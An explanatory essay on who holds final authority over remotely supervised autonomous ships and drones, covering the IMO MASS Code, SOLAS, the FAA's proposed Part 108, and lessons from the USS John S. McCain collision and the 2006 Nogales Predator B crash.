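# Who holds overriding authority over an autonomous agent when supervision is remote and shared

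## What overriding authority is, and how supervision came to be remote and shared

Overriding authority is the power to make the final decision on safety, even if others involved, including an employer, object. The phrase comes from merchant shipping, where this power belongs to the master, the person in command of a ship. Aircraft pilots have nearly the same power. Both rules developed when the person in command travelled aboard, commanded only that vehicle, and could die if it sank or crashed.

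An autonomous agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, disrupts this arrangement. Its supervisor, the person who watches it and may intervene, can be in another country, watching several other agents on the same screens. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, is often a different company from the developer, which designed the software and continues to update it. Any of them might claim final authority in an emergency or be held responsible for the result. The rules for crewed ships are the natural place to start, because the debate over autonomous ships is largely about how to apply those rules to them.

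### The master's last word

Allan McDougall's *Unmanned Ships*, published in The Maritime Executive, traces a ship master's authority back to the sea law of ancient Rhodes. McDougall is a security specialist and says he is not a lawyer. The master's authority now rests on three provisions in treaties or codes of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

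Two of them are in the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*, usually known as SOLAS. Regulation V/34-1 binds the owner, the charterer who has hired the ship, the company operating it and "any other person". None of them may stop or restrict the master from making or carrying out a decision that the master judges necessary to protect life at sea and the marine environment. A company therefore cannot concede the decision and then block the order that carries it out. The test is the master's own professional judgement, so an owner who thinks the master over-cautious cannot overrule the decision on that ground.

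Regulation XI-2/8 extends the protection to decisions about the ship's security. The master may refuse to let people aboard, except officials authorised by a government, and may refuse to load cargo, including containers. When a safety rule conflicts with a security rule, as when a door locked against intruders is also the crew's way out of a fire, the master must put safety first. The master may then improvise temporary security measures and must tell the ship's flag state, the country where it is registered.

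The words "overriding authority" come from paragraph 5.2 of IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, mandatory since July 1998, and appear in neither regulation. Every shipping company must keep a safety management system, a set of written procedures that auditors check. The company must limit its own power in these procedures by establishing that the master has the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions on safety and pollution prevention, and to ask the company for help. Paragraph 6.1 also requires the company to give the master the support the job needs.

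Most uses of this power are routine. Elsayed points out in *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute, that every day masters refuse to leave port in bad weather, and that offshore vessels turn back mid-job because the master is not sure the people on board are safe.

There are several reasons to restrict an employer this way. Delay costs the company money, so its managers have a reason to judge the weather less dangerous than the master does. Managers have also made serious mistakes. IMO dates the ISM Code to the late 1980s, when accident investigations had found major errors by management. *Guidance notes for videos*, from the ship insurers' group IGP&I, describes masters as experts whom others should trust with difficult decisions. Elsayed adds that a master on board wants to live and decides accordingly.

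These reasons do not all apply equally to a supervisor ashore. The conflict of interest is just as strong, because the supervisor still works for someone. Supervisors can bring their expertise ashore, but they can no longer learn anything from the motion of the deck. They also no longer have to fear drowning.

The master's authority also has limits, even on an ordinary ship. Despite the phrase "any other person", SOLAS itself allows officers of a port state to detain a ship or expel it from port over security failings. A rescue service, or the master of a ship in distress, may requisition a nearby ship to help, and its master must then comply. *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, which Britain's Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions used to put an earlier SOLAS rule into national law, left the powers of pilots and harbour masters intact. The master's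 authority is strongest against people with a commercial interest in the voyage and much weaker against public officials.

Some masters hesitate to use their authority because they fear repercussions, according to IGP&I, which advises managers ashore to promise support without any threat of consequences. An employer can make a master afraid to make a cautious decision without ever formally restricting the master's authority.

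The present wording of V/34-1 dates from IMO's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004), in force since July 2006. It covers safety of life at sea, whereas the British regulations of 1997 had protected decisions necessary for safe navigation. Most of the resolution deals with people rescued from the water. It makes sense to address rescue and the master's authority together, because a master who turns aside to pick up survivors uses the owner's time and fuel.

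### The pilot in command

Aviation adopted its rule on command later, once more than one person could plausibly give the order. Before 1930 there was little need to name a commander, according to AIN (2018), an aviation news outlet. That changed with flying boats such as the Pan Am Clippers, which carried several crew members and needed someone in charge of them.

The American rule has changed little since the 1930s. Section 91.3 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" on it. In an in-flight emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may break any of the operating rules in that part of the code, as far as the emergency requires, and must send the regulator a written report if asked.

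Shipping and aviation give similar authority to the master and the pilot, but in different ways. SOLAS does so mainly by forbidding others to interfere with the master's decisions, and it covers only decisions about safety, security and the environment. The American rule gives the pilot authority over the whole operation of the aircraft, and the same sentence makes the pilot responsible for it.

For small drones, section 107.19 of the eCFR, *Remote pilot in command*, makes the remote pilot the final authority in nearly the same words as section 91.3. Someone must designate that pilot before or during the flight. The section also adds two duties that section 91.3 lacks: the remote pilot must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules, and must make sure that it will pose no undue hazard to people or property if control fails for any reason. Because a pilot on the ground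 doesn't have a cockpit's controls within reach, the regulator has to require the means of control separately and plan for their loss.

### How the watching moved ashore

Shore staff have long supervised ships from a distance, but only loosely. Under the ISM Code, a company should designate someone ashore, with direct access to top management, whose job includes monitoring the safety of each ship. Under SOLAS, ships of 500 gross tonnage and above on international voyages longer than 48 hours send their company a daily report of position, course, speed and any conditions affecting the voyage. Nobody can steer a ship with one message a day, so the person ashore could advise or press the master, but the master decided.

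Cameras, sensors and satellite links remove that practical barrier. A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. In 2018, IMO's committees began reviewing how their existing rules could accommodate autonomous and remotely operated ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). The review led to the MASS (maritime autonomous surface ships) Code, a safety code for cargo ships of this kind. IMO adopted the code in May 2026, but it is not yet mandatory. Its text is an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

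In shipping, one centre may operate several ships, one ship may have more than one approved centre, and a specialist company may run the centre under its own certificate. Adding a ship can change the risk for the others. In the Code's example, a flag state that has approved a centre's operators to control one ship may need to re-examine the assumptions behind that approval when a second ship is added.

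Crewless or remotely operated ships are still limited in number, though successful trials are growing, according to an IMO notice carried by IFSMA, the international federation of shipmasters' associations. The rules are also unfinished. gCaptain reports that the key unresolved issues in IMO's own review included the legal role of the master, the responsibilities of remote operators and liability for autonomous decisions.

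### A cargo ship with nobody aboard

The running example is an imaginary container ship with no crew. A shipping company, the deployer, owns and operates the ship. Another firm, the developer, supplies the navigation software. A supervisor in a centre ashore watches this ship and others at the same time on a set of screens.

Many people could give this ship an order. The supervisor can change its course from the console, and the master, if that is a different person, can tell the supervisor to do so. A manager at the shipping company or a charterer with a delivery date can ask for more speed. If the owner has hired a specialist firm to run the centre, that firm's shift manager can influence who watches what. The developer can send an update, without speaking to anyone, that changes how much room the ship leaves when passing other vessels. A harbour master can direct the ship in port, and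 a rescue service may call on it for help. The software issues helm orders all day. On a crewed ship, V/34-1 settles most of these conflicts because the commercial parties may not obstruct the master on the bridge, but this ship has nobody on its bridge.

Suppose that at three in the morning the satellite link drops, and for ten minutes nobody ashore can see or steer the ship. A fishing boat crosses ahead, the software turns too late, and the two collide. Four things that a master on the bridge would largely have held together have now come apart:

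- Overriding authority stayed with the person in command ashore. Nobody had taken it away, and for those ten minutes it was worth nothing.
- Practical control, the ability to change what the ship does, lay with the software alone.
- Responsibility, the duty to see that the ship is operated safely, lay at least partly with the shipping company, which had chosen the route, the link and the plan for losing the link.
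- Liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm or to be punished for it, is still open. Depending on the country and on what the logs show, a court might place it on the owner, the developer or the person in command.

Existing law already transfers one of these without the others. The master of a ship that loses containers overboard must report the loss to nearby ships and to the authorities. If the crew abandons the ship, the duty to report passes to the company under SOLAS, although the company gains no control over the ship.

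### Words for time and attention

Overriding is the act of taking control of a function from the system or person that currently has it. Overriding authority is the right to the final say, which a person can hold without ever using it.

Control can pass from the software to a person in two ways. In a handover, the software detects a problem and passes control to the person. In a takeover, the person detects the problem and takes control. Neither changes who is in command. In a transfer of command, one person passes command to another, for instance at the end of a shift in the centre.

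Whoever receives control needs situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. An officer on a bridge has been building it up since the watch began, but a supervisor whose attention was on a different ship may have to start almost from nothing. Takeover time, in a handover or a takeover, runs from the alert or first detection until the person receiving control understands the situation and is ready to act. The time budget is the time left until it is too late for anyone to save the situation.

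In an invented example, the ship is travelling at 12 knots, or a nautical mile every five minutes, and needs half a mile to turn clear of an obstacle. If the software raises the alarm two miles from a drifting barge, the supervisor has a mile and a half before the ship must turn, which gives a time budget of seven and a half minutes. A takeover time of four minutes fits comfortably. If the alarm comes at one mile, the budget is only two and a half minutes, and the same takeover time is too long. Whether a takeover time is short enough therefore depends on the time budget, which depends heavily on how early the software detects trouble.

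Workload is the demand a task puts on a person's attention and effort. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or body sensors. It matters in the example because the supervisor's other ships still need attention while this one has its emergency.

When no person can step in, the ship needs a fallback state, which is a predefined safer condition that an agent enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. For the cargo ship, this could mean slowing down, holding position or heading for open water. The right choice depends on where the ship is, since stopping in a busy traffic lane creates a new danger. Someone also has to make that choice in advance, perhaps months before it is needed, and that person may work for the developer and never have heard of the supervisor.

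### Four views

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about who should have the last word over the ship. Four views divide the field:

- One named person should hold overriding authority at every moment, wherever that person sits.
- The deployer, here the shipping company, should hold it as an organisation.
- The developer should keep a share of it, such as the power to stop or restrict the software it built.
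- It should go to whoever can still act in time, even if that is the machine.

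## The view that one named person must hold it

At least six people can give the crewless container ship an order, and two of them may do so in the same minute. If the supervisor wants to turn to starboard while the shift manager wants to stop, someone has to decide, and everyone has to know beforehand who that is. People who favour a single commander care more about settling this in advance than about where the commander is located.

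A company could also settle such disputes, but SOLAS regulation V/34-1 protects the master's judgement from interference by the company, and that protection would not work if the company itself held the authority. An individual also risks losing a professional certificate. And when a coastguard or the crew of a nearby ship asks who is in charge, they can speak to that person.

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), which announces the MASS Code, puts overall responsibility on the master at all times, whether or not the master is on board. Elsayed's article for the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, was written while the code was being drafted and is more wary of command from shore. Elsayed argues that having a master does not make a ship less autonomous, because the master may hardly touch the controls in normal operation and still have the authority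 and tools to take over. On this view, the existing rules on the master do not need to change yet.

Elsayed argues, though, that the master should be on board whenever anyone else is, because help may be far away in the open sea, satellite links are unreliable, and emergencies differ. Elsayed worries especially about trials in which a ship carries technicians, scientists or software developers but nobody competent to run it. Flag and coastal states could grant exemptions close to shore, or in oil fields and wind farms, where rescuers are near and someone has quantified the risks. The Nautical Institute raised the same concern at IMO while the code was being drafted, and IMO adopted a rule very close to what the Institute wanted.

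### What the MASS Code requires

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) supplements SOLAS and the ISM Code, so the ban on obstructing the master still applies. Part II contains principles for every ship under the code. Part III covers particular functions, such as navigation, and a flag state may agree to waive Part III chapters depending on how the ship will operate.

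Under paragraph II/8.7.3, the core of the single-commander view, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it, whatever the mode of operation, and who has the means to intervene when necessary. Even a ship that steers itself from port to port has a master. The code's definition of "agent" covers both humans and software, so software may perform or supervise a task, but it cannot be the master.

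The words "overriding authority" appear once, in II/11.2.3.5, which says that a company writing its safety management system should consider "maintenance of the principle of the overriding authority of the master". This is one item in a list about the safety and well-being of personnel, alongside emotional pressure and stress. The item would carry little weight on its own, but the ISM Code already obliges the company to establish that authority, and the new item makes the company maintain it in remote operation.

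The manning rules, II/14.2.1.10 to 14.2.1.15, are more specific:

- The master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times.
- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, but if there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be there too.
- A ship may have several masters in one voyage, but only one at any given time.
- When command passes to a centre, within a centre or between centres, the incoming master needs enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness, and must be fully familiar with the ship and the centre before assuming responsibility.

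The rule about people on board is stricter than Elsayed's proposal because it has no exemption for wind farms or coastal waters. IMO also doesn't seem to have resolved how the rule applies to rescued survivors. Under III/21.2.4, a ship that picks up survivors should be able to accommodate them safely and let them talk to the centre ashore, which suggests that they might be the only people aboard. Read literally, the rule would then require a master on board, though the nearest one may be a thousand miles away. A sensible flag state would probably read the rule as covering only people who board as part of planned operations, but the text does not limit it that way.

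Under III/16.4.1, the autonomous navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any change to one, until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. If the software writes the plan itself, it must present the plan in a form that the master can approve. Once the plan is approved, the software follows the route within preset limits and may turn to avoid a collision without further approval, but it should alert the master if conditions call for a departure from the plan.

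The master should receive alerts, and have access to the system that manages them, at all times (II/13.3.9). However, only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence an alert, although other screens may display it. Once an emergency alarm goes off, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

Under paragraph III/16.5, anyone at a place where people can control the navigation should also be able to override the navigation system from there. The override should be simple to operate, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. An override that runs on the same computer as the navigation software could freeze along with it. IMO does not reserve the override for the master, so a supervisor who sees the ship turning the wrong way can use it and explain afterwards.

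III/18.2.5 prevents people from controlling the ship from several places at once. The stations must be able to transfer and synchronise all the necessary information. Displays in the centre and on board should clearly show which station has control, and the ship must not lose control during a transfer.

IMO's placement of these rules creates some tension. The rules that name the master and set the master's duties are in part II and apply to every ship under the code, but those that give the master practical power over the voyage plan, the override and the location of control are in part III, where a flag state can waive whole chapters. IMO presumably meant the waiver for ships that lack the function in question, but the wording is looser than that.

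### A change of master at six in the morning

On a conventional ship, the same master usually stays for weeks or months and sleeps a short walk from the bridge. A master working at a centre ashore will want to go home. Since the code places the master either on board or at a centre, going home means giving up command, perhaps every day. Moving the master ashore therefore makes handing over command routine rather than occasional, so the rules for it matter much more.

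Suppose that our container ship has two masters on this voyage, both based at the centre, and that a supervisor sits at the console under their command. The night master's shift ends at six. The morning master arrives at twenty to six, not yet in command, and has to take in the approved voyage plan, the traffic ahead, the state of the satellite link and the open alerts. If the morning master has never commanded this ship before, twenty minutes will not be enough, because the rule requires full familiarity with the ship and the centre as well as with the events of the night.

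At ten to six the software raises an alert about a drifting barge. The night master is still responsible and has to deal with it. If the barge is still a danger at six, the morning master may not yet understand the situation well enough to take over, in which case the night master stays. Command passes, in full, only when the morning master is ready. They never share it, although the morning master can point out something the night master has missed.

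The supervisor has stayed at the same console throughout, so control has not moved with command. Half an hour later that console freezes, and the supervisor crosses the room to a spare one, which moves control but not command. The spare console must have the same information as the frozen one, nobody may steer from both, and everyone concerned must be able to see which one is live.

The charterer then calls to ask for two more knots to make an earlier berth. If the extra speed changes the voyage plan, the software should not accept the request until the morning master has approved it. Under V/34-1, the charterer cannot override a refusal on safety grounds. The charterer also cannot get approval from the night master, who no longer has any authority over the ship.

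This example is tidy because I assumed patient masters and a slow barge. Failures in real transfers show which of these rules matter most.

### The destroyer that had not lost its steering

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. One sailor at the helm station controlled both the steering and the engines. The commanding officer ordered the crew to staff the neighbouring station, the lee helm. The plan was to move control of the propellers there and leave the steering at the helm.

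During the change, a crew member accidentally transferred the steering too, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. The sailor at the helm could no longer steer and believed the steering had failed, but it was working throughout from the station alongside.

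Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* reports that steering control moved at 05:20:39. The rudder went from 3 degrees starboard to zero, and the ship began to swing to port, towards the tanker. The crew then tried to slow down, but the two throttles were no longer linked. The port engine dropped to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard engine stayed at 87, which tightened the turn. From 05:23, steering control passed back and forth between the bridge and an aft station over 26 seconds, and the rudder briefly went hard to port while the aft station had control. The bridge crew regained the steering and turned to starboard less than a minute before the collision, too late to avoid it. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

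An override is of little use to people who misunderstand what it does. A large red button on the bridge would have returned the steering to the helm. It was simple and quick, much as III/16.5 requires, but nobody pressed it because the crew thought it sent the steering aft. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in full by the boating magazine PassageMaker, pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision.

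The investigators identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The written instructions on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations. The touch-screen design made mistakes more likely, and the crew were tired. The 14 people in the wheelhouse had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24. The NTSB also faulted the decision to rearrange the controls so close to other ships.

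The McCain accident is strong evidence that displays must show where control lies, but weaker evidence that a ship must have only one master. The crew lost track of which station had the steering, but the ship had one commanding officer throughout, and the findings describe no dispute over who that was. The accident supports the single-master rule only by extension. If a crew in one room, under one captain, can lose track of the steering for three minutes, two people in different cities who each believe they are in command could do worse.

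The collision also shows a risk of immediate overrides. The ship was steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. According to the Navy's report, quoted in Paradies (2017), every other control station had a standing offer of control and could take the steering through a drop-down menu. In an emergency, someone needs to be able to take control at once, without the other station's consent, but this ability also allowed steering control to be transferred by mistake. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. For the cargo ship, the equivalent would be an override that is immediate but hard to trigger by accident, with an unmistakable signal at the station that has just lost control.

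### The drone whose engine stopped at the switch

The crash of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 is closer to the cargo ship's situation because the pilot was on the ground. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it to watch the border, while the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot under contract.

The control station had two almost identical consoles. Normally a pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. The same lever did different things on each, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007). On the flying console it controlled the fuel valve, and its middle position shut the engine down. On the camera console it controlled the camera's iris, and it usually sat in the middle position, which locked the iris.

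The pilot took over the flight at three in the morning after a normal briefing. The flying console soon locked up, and the pilot decided to switch control to the camera console. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for matching the levers on the new console to those on the old one. The agent had left the room, the other seat had no pilot in it, and the pilot, who later described being in a "hurry", did not use the checklist. The lever on the camera console was in its usual middle position. When control switched, that lever became a fuel control, and its position cut off the engine.

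The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. An alarm sounded, but every warning used the same tone, and the technician in the room took it for the loss of a satellite link. The pilot then shut off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its programmed routine for a lost link, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course. Without an engine, the aircraft could not climb, and it sank below the ground antenna's line of sight. It had also turned off its satellite system to save battery power, and the automatic engine restart depended on that system.

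An instructor arrived from across the airfield and saw that the console levers were in the wrong positions, but by then nobody could reach the aircraft. The aviation-safety site SKYbrary's entry *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* adds that the pilot did not know where the drone was when air traffic control asked. The drone came down within 100 yards of a house and hurt nobody.

The pilot had 27 hours on this model and 519 on an earlier Predator, whose console had no such lever to match. Training records showed that the pilot had not completed the modules on handing over control, on the ground or in the air. Customs and Border Protection had given the pilot only verbal approval to fly, on condition that an instructor was present in the control station, but the instructor was in another building.

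The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause in its synopsis, *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007). It listed the repeated console lockups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance and the operator's weak oversight of the programme as factors. It recommended changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, clearer warnings ranked by urgency, and keeping a backup pilot, or someone who could provide equivalent safety, readily available during flights.

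Here too, nobody disputed who was flying. One person controlled the aircraft before and after the switch between consoles, but it crashed because the consoles were in different states. Only the part of III/18.2.5 on synchronising information between stations addresses this. Synchronisation would help if it included the positions of physical levers, but IMO does not say so explicitly.

The recommendation for a backup pilot complicates the single-commander view. A second qualified person might have read out the checklist or noticed the lever without claiming command. One person can have the final word while several others can see what that person is doing and speak up. A company would be misreading the "one master" rule if it treated it as a reason to leave the master alone in the room.

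### When the title is empty

The Nogales pilot was in charge but did not know what was happening. Critics of the single-commander view can fairly ask whether the title gives its holder any real control. A company could appoint a master ashore and give that person many ships to monitor and only thirty seconds' warning of a problem. The master could then be blamed for an accident without having been able to command the ship.

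IMO attaches conditions. Under II/8.7.4, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. Paragraph II/10.7 applies this to the software, which should give people accurate, timely and unambiguous information, let them check at any time whether it is working properly, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption. The software should also confirm, where necessary, that their commands have had an effect. The helmsman on the McCain and the pilot at Nogales both lacked this kind of feedback.

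These conditions make the single-commander view considerably stronger. On this reading, if the master is bound to get too little warning, that is a sign the ship does not comply with the code, and the remedy is to change the software or staffing before it sails.

But none of the conditions includes a number. A single figure for all ships would make little sense, since ten minutes may be ample in mid-ocean and useless in the Singapore Strait, but IMO does not ask for a figure for each ship either. Much depends on the flag state that approves the ship. It should receive a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, detailed enough to evaluate the operators' expected workload. Remote operators should also take part in realistic trials before certification. A strict flag state could use those trials to check whether the time is ample, while a lenient one could accept the company's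 assurance.

The code also does not specify what follows when the conditions fail at sea. It makes the master responsible "at all times", with no exception for a master whom the software warned too late or not at all. A court might still decline to punish someone who had no chance to carry out that duty. But the objection remains partly unanswered, because the code firmly assigns the role to the master while leaving vague the rules that would make it workable.

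### No limit on ships per master

A ship may have only one master at a time, but IMO's code does not limit how many ships one master may command. If a ship has people on board, its master must be there in person, which in effect limits the master to one such ship. No limit applies to crewless ships.

A few rules come close to addressing this. A centre that operates several ships needs a separate manning document for each, plus a plan for watchkeeping and other tasks across all of them, which every flag state involved must approve (II/5.9.4). Adding a second ship to a centre may reopen the original approval (II/6.4.2). Screens that show alerts for several ships should group the alerts by ship and let an operator pass some ships' alerts to another station (II/13.4.2). The centre's certificate comes with a record of its operational restrictions, in which a flag state could set a maximum.

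Suppose one master is responsible for five crewless ships and a fire breaks out on one of them. Under the emergency rule, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency is over. The other four still need a master who is responsible at all times. Either the same person remains responsible for them while fighting the fire, or someone else takes command. A replacement needs time to become familiar with each ship, and time is scarce during an emergency. A centre that takes both rules seriously would therefore keep a spare master on duty who already knows the ships, although IMO does not require one.

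The appeal of the single-commander view depends on the commander being able to pay attention. A rule of one master per ship protects against conflicting orders, but it doesn't stop one master from having so many ships that none gets an order in time.

### A voluntary code until 2032

For now, flag states can decide how far to apply the code. IMO adopted it at the Maritime Safety Committee session of 13 to 22 May 2026 and invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July. Its provisions are worded as what ships and companies "should" do. SOLAS and the other mandatory instruments still bind the ships concerned, and a voluntary code cannot settle whether the law of the sea accepts a master ashore.

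IMO plans to test the code in practice before making it mandatory, in what it calls an experience-building phase. The committee's next session, in December 2026, was due to re-establish a working group to design this trial, but no outcome was public as of early December. Work is due in 2028 on the mandatory version, which will draw on the trial's results, and on a new chapter of SOLAS to give it legal force. IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030, and it would take effect on 1 January 2032.

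## The view that the deployer should hold it

The main reason for giving authority to the deployer as an organisation is that it can fix problems that an individual supervisor can't. A master may command five crewless ships from shore, but the shipping company chose that number, along with the size of each watch, the training and the satellite contract. If command fails because the master has too many ships and too little warning, the company can change those arrangements.

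Accident investigators often fault the organisation, as the NTSB did after both the McCain collision and the Nogales crash. Replacing the helmsman or the pilot would not have changed the training or staffing.

An organisation can also notice things that no single supervisor can. Suppose a delivery firm has 40 drones in the air, supervised from four desks with ten drones each. One drone drifts off its route in a gust, and its supervisor sends it home. Ten minutes later the same thing happens at another desk. Each incident on its own looks like the effect of wind. Someone who receives both reports might notice that both drones took the same software update the night before, but only someone with authority over all four desks can ground the fleet. The firm also keeps a record of the drift, so the next morning's supervisors can read about it even though they may never meet the people who saw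 it.

One difficulty is that an organisation acts through its staff, so any rule that gives it authority has to specify which of them may stop a flight.

### Replacing the remote pilot

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to do this in August 2025 with a proposal titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. It covers drones that fly at low altitude, out of their operators' sight, for work such as package delivery, farming and surveying. Companies now fly these drones under a mix of waivers and exemptions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The proposal would replace these with a new Part 108 of the federal aviation rules.

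Part 108 is not yet law. The FAA sent the final version for White House review in July 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under review on 8 December, after Congress's deadline had passed. The final text may differ from the proposal.

Under the current rule for small drones, the remote pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. Part 108 would eliminate that role. Commercial UAV News describes the change as a move from certifying individuals to holding organisations accountable. The FAA would no longer license the person at the console, and the operator (the FAA's term for the deployer) would have to make sure that everyone involved in a flight is qualified.

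The operator would fill two posts. Despite the title, the "operations supervisor" is a manager who need not watch any particular aircraft. This manager would be responsible for overall safety, compliance and the adequacy of staff training, according to Autonomy Global (2025), a trade publication that cites section 108.305 of the proposal. The "flight coordinator" is closer to what earlier sections called a supervisor. AirData, a drone software company, describes coordinators as monitoring flights in real time and intervening when necessary.

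The training company Pilot Institute quotes the FAA as making the operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safe and secure operation of all the operator's unmanned aircraft. This is almost the wording of the pilot's rule, applied to a fleet instead of one aircraft. The FAA would therefore give final authority to a person inside the company, not to the company itself, which makes the proposal closer to the single-commander view than the phrase "organisational accountability" suggests.

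The company has much more influence over an operations supervisor than over a remote pilot, though. It chooses the supervisor, who can qualify through training, experience or expertise. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need an FAA pilot certificate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A supervisor who quarrels with the company therefore has only the job to rely on, whereas a remote pilot keeps the certificate and can take it to another employer.

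Either the coordinator or the operations supervisor could stop a flight. The coordinator would usually act first because they are the one watching. Under the wording, the supervisor would prevail in a disagreement, whether the coordinator wanted to land or continue.

### Flights that nobody is assigned to watch

It's less clear when an operator would need a coordinator. An FAA fact sheet presents both posts as required in its section on certificated operators, who run the riskier operations. Crowell & Moring read the proposal as requiring an operations supervisor in every case but coordinators only as needed. *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, from Autonomy Global, reports that a single supervisor could oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some cases, for example after the system has passed a particular validation check. It adds that some experts find the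 distinctions inconsistent.

On the looser reading, a drone could fly with nobody assigned to it, although the operations supervisor would still have final authority over it. The IMO's code for autonomous ships allows something similar, since it doesn't limit the number of ships per master. But under the code, flag states and companies should also staff each ship's watch, and the people responsible should be ready to take over from the software at any time.

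According to AirData, one coordinator could oversee several aircraft at once. The proposal's caps on fleet size do not specify how many. Operators doing lower-risk work could use a permit, which the FAA says it could issue promptly. DroneLife reports that permit holders could have up to 100 drones for package delivery, 25 for agriculture, surveying and most other uses, and one for recreation. A company that wants more would have to apply for a certificate, which brings a thorough review and closer oversight. A surveying firm with 25 drones would comply with its cap whether it employed five coordinators or one.

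The case for the deployer is that the company deserves authority because it sets the number of aircraft per person. This argument works only if someone outside the company can ask why it chose that number. The FAA could ask while reviewing a certificate, but it has less opportunity with a permit that it means to issue quickly, which weakens the case.

### What pilots and operators objected to

The FAA received 1,025,014 comments. The aviation magazine Flying reports that pilots and the drone industry are widely divided, and that groups including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) and the Air Line Pilots Association fear more risk to crewed aircraft. AOPA (2025) says in its comment that it has 300,000 members, tens of thousands of whom also fly drones. TTD, a federation of 39 transport unions, endorsed the airline pilots' comments.

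Some of the most specific criticism concerned the coordinators' qualifications. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2025), Pilot Institute compared coordinators with aircraft dispatchers, who plan and follow airline flights from the ground. Dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training at an approved school, whereas Part 108 has no comparable test for coordinators. Pilot Institute warned that companies could get away with minimal training. It wanted every coordinator to hold the existing remote pilot certificate, with an extra rating for autonomous flights beyond visual line of sight.

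Pilot Institute sells pilot training and would profit from this requirement, but the comparison is a good one. Under section 121.533 of the FAA's airline rules, the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them believes it cannot continue safely as planned. Aviation has therefore long allowed someone who is following several flights from a company office to stop one of them. But the FAA issues the dispatcher's certificate, and the airline cannot revoke it.

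A second group of objections concerned manual control. According to DLA Piper's summary of the comments, coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems rather than fly the aircraft directly. Industry groups and many operators argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots.

The Nogales crash only partly supports this objection. A console that accepted only commands such as "return to base" would have prevented the pilot's mistake with the lever. But automation did not save the aircraft afterwards, and an instructor in the room might have.

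DroneUp's position is more telling than that of pilots' groups, which have jobs to protect. DroneUp operates drones and could presumably save on wages under Part 108, yet it "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot. At a minimum, it wants the FAA to rename the coordinator a "Remote Operational Control Specialist" and to match the training to that of the specialists who support air-ambulance helicopters from the ground. However, as an established operator, DroneUp may also favor rules that burden newcomers.

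In January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period on electronic conspicuity (equipment that makes an aircraft's position visible to others) and right of way. Neither issue affects who has final authority inside the company.

### A centre that belongs to someone else

Part 108 treats the operator as a single organisation. In shipping, the owner may hire a specialist firm to run the remote operations centre, as paragraph II/11.3 of the IMO's MASS Code provides. If the flag state is satisfied, the firm may set up its own safety management system for its centres. The firm then needs a document of compliance, and each centre needs a management certificate. This copies the ISM Code's arrangement for shipping companies.

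The shipping company still has a role. The centre's system should supplement the ship's own and maintain the level of safety the ship's system has already established, and the centre's certificate should set out how the two systems relate. Under II/5.7.2, the shipping company should also document how it divides tasks between itself, the centre and the ship. Without that document, each firm could believe the other was responsible for, say, deciding when the weather is too bad for the satellite link.

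A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. If one certificate lapses or a flag state withdraws it, that state should review the effect on the other certificates it has issued to the same centre (II/5.6.2). IMO does not extend this review to other flag states. If a centre runs ships under three flags, one state could withdraw a certificate while the other two left theirs in place, perhaps without knowing about the withdrawal.

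This design gives management to companies but leaves final authority with the master, and it doesn't specify which company employs the master. Suppose the master of our container ship works for the hired centre and refuses the charterer's request for two more knots. Unless its contract includes a bonus, the centre earns nothing extra from an early arrival, so it has less reason than the owner to object to the refusal. But the centre wants to keep the contract, and an owner whose ships are often late may look for a centre with bolder masters.

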